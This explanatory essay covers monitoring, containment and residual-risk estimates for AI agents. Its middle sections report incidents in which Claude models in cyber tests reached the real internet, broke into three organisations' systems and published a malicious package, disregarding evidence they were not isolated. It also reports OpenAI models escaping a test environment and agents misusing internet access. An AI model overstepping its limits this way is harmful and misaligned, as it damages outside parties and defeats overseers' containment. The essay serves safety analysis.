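An automated monitor can check every payment and send the suspicious ones to a clerk. Suppose ten of about 10,000 payments a day are wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the good ones. The clerk then reviews about 109 payments a day, only nine of them wrong. The monitor misses one wrong payment, and if the clerk, used to false alarms, approves one of the nine, two go out each day instead of ten. The monitor has to hold each suspicious payment until the clerk decides, or the money will already have gone.

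The estimate depends on the monitor's catch rate, which is hard to know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Finally, the company can restrict what the agent can access. It might allow payments only to approved suppliers, up to £1,000 each and £100,000 a day. If someone checks the accounts every five days, the agent can lose at most £500,000 between checks. Small errors within the limits continue, but the worst case no longer depends on a person's reaction time. Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that these systems may need such guardrails before deployment. The remaining danger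 is that a limit fails without anyone noticing.

### The missing barrier in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic relied on a limit of this kind when it tested how well its Claude models could attack computer networks. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic removed some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and told them they had no internet access.

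The barrier was absent because a misconfiguration had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew about it. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

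Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review and stopped all cyber tests on 23 July, and found the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that it had found those runs in August, along with a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. An organisation that finds an unexpected failure should therefore also ask what reason it has to think its first search would have found other failures.

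Sampling would probably not have revealed the problem. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run, and had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its single layer of defence.

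The effect on a risk estimate can be enormous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tries to attack an outside system in one run out of 1,000 and that isolation fails once in 10,000 attempts:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = one successful attack in ten million runs

With the connection open, isolation stops nothing, and the figure is one in 1,000. Every other number in the estimate could have been right.

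In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By September, having learned more, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also a cause. They had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would take harmful actions to complete a task. Closing the open connection would have restored the earlier level of risk if it had been the only problem, but when models are reckless, safety also depends more on every other barrier. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%, though Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

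In the company's defence, it published the incidents itself, the models stayed focused on their assigned tasks, and the company found no attempt to conceal evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and more safeguards are running. Those are reasons not to apply the 80% figure to ordinary customers, but someone still has to check separately that all the safeguards in ordinary use are in place.

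Anthropic restarted its internal cyber tests after adding a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, which most directly addresses the original mistake. AISI's incident was different because its agents misused internet access it had deliberately given them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of the tests' design. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. Both organisations had to work out their conditions for resuming during a pause, whereas the hospital's plan sets them in advance.

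### When the monitors become less reliable

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A developer's earlier estimate of residual risk may therefore be too low even if its monitor and staff have not changed. Suppose a monitor missed 5% of harmful actions by last year's model and misses 20% by this year's. If both models attempt the same number, four times as many now get through. The monitor also raises fewer alarms, so the new model may look better behaved in the developer's records.

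Developers should therefore record the name of the model and the date of the test with a monitor's PFD. When the model changes, the developer should repeat the test before relying on the old figure, and treat the decision to accept the risk as unsettled until the new result is available.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their agents after the summer's incidents but have not improved as quickly at detecting a loss of control. Anthropic did not know about an open connection for months, which supports Verma's concern. For now, containment is still more dependable than detection, because engineers can test whether a connection is closed without interpreting a model's behaviour. A developer that cannot measure how often its monitor fails should calculate the risk with the monitor's probability of failure on demand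 (PFD) set to 1. If the result is intolerable, the developer should reduce what the agent can reach until the risk is tolerable without the monitor.
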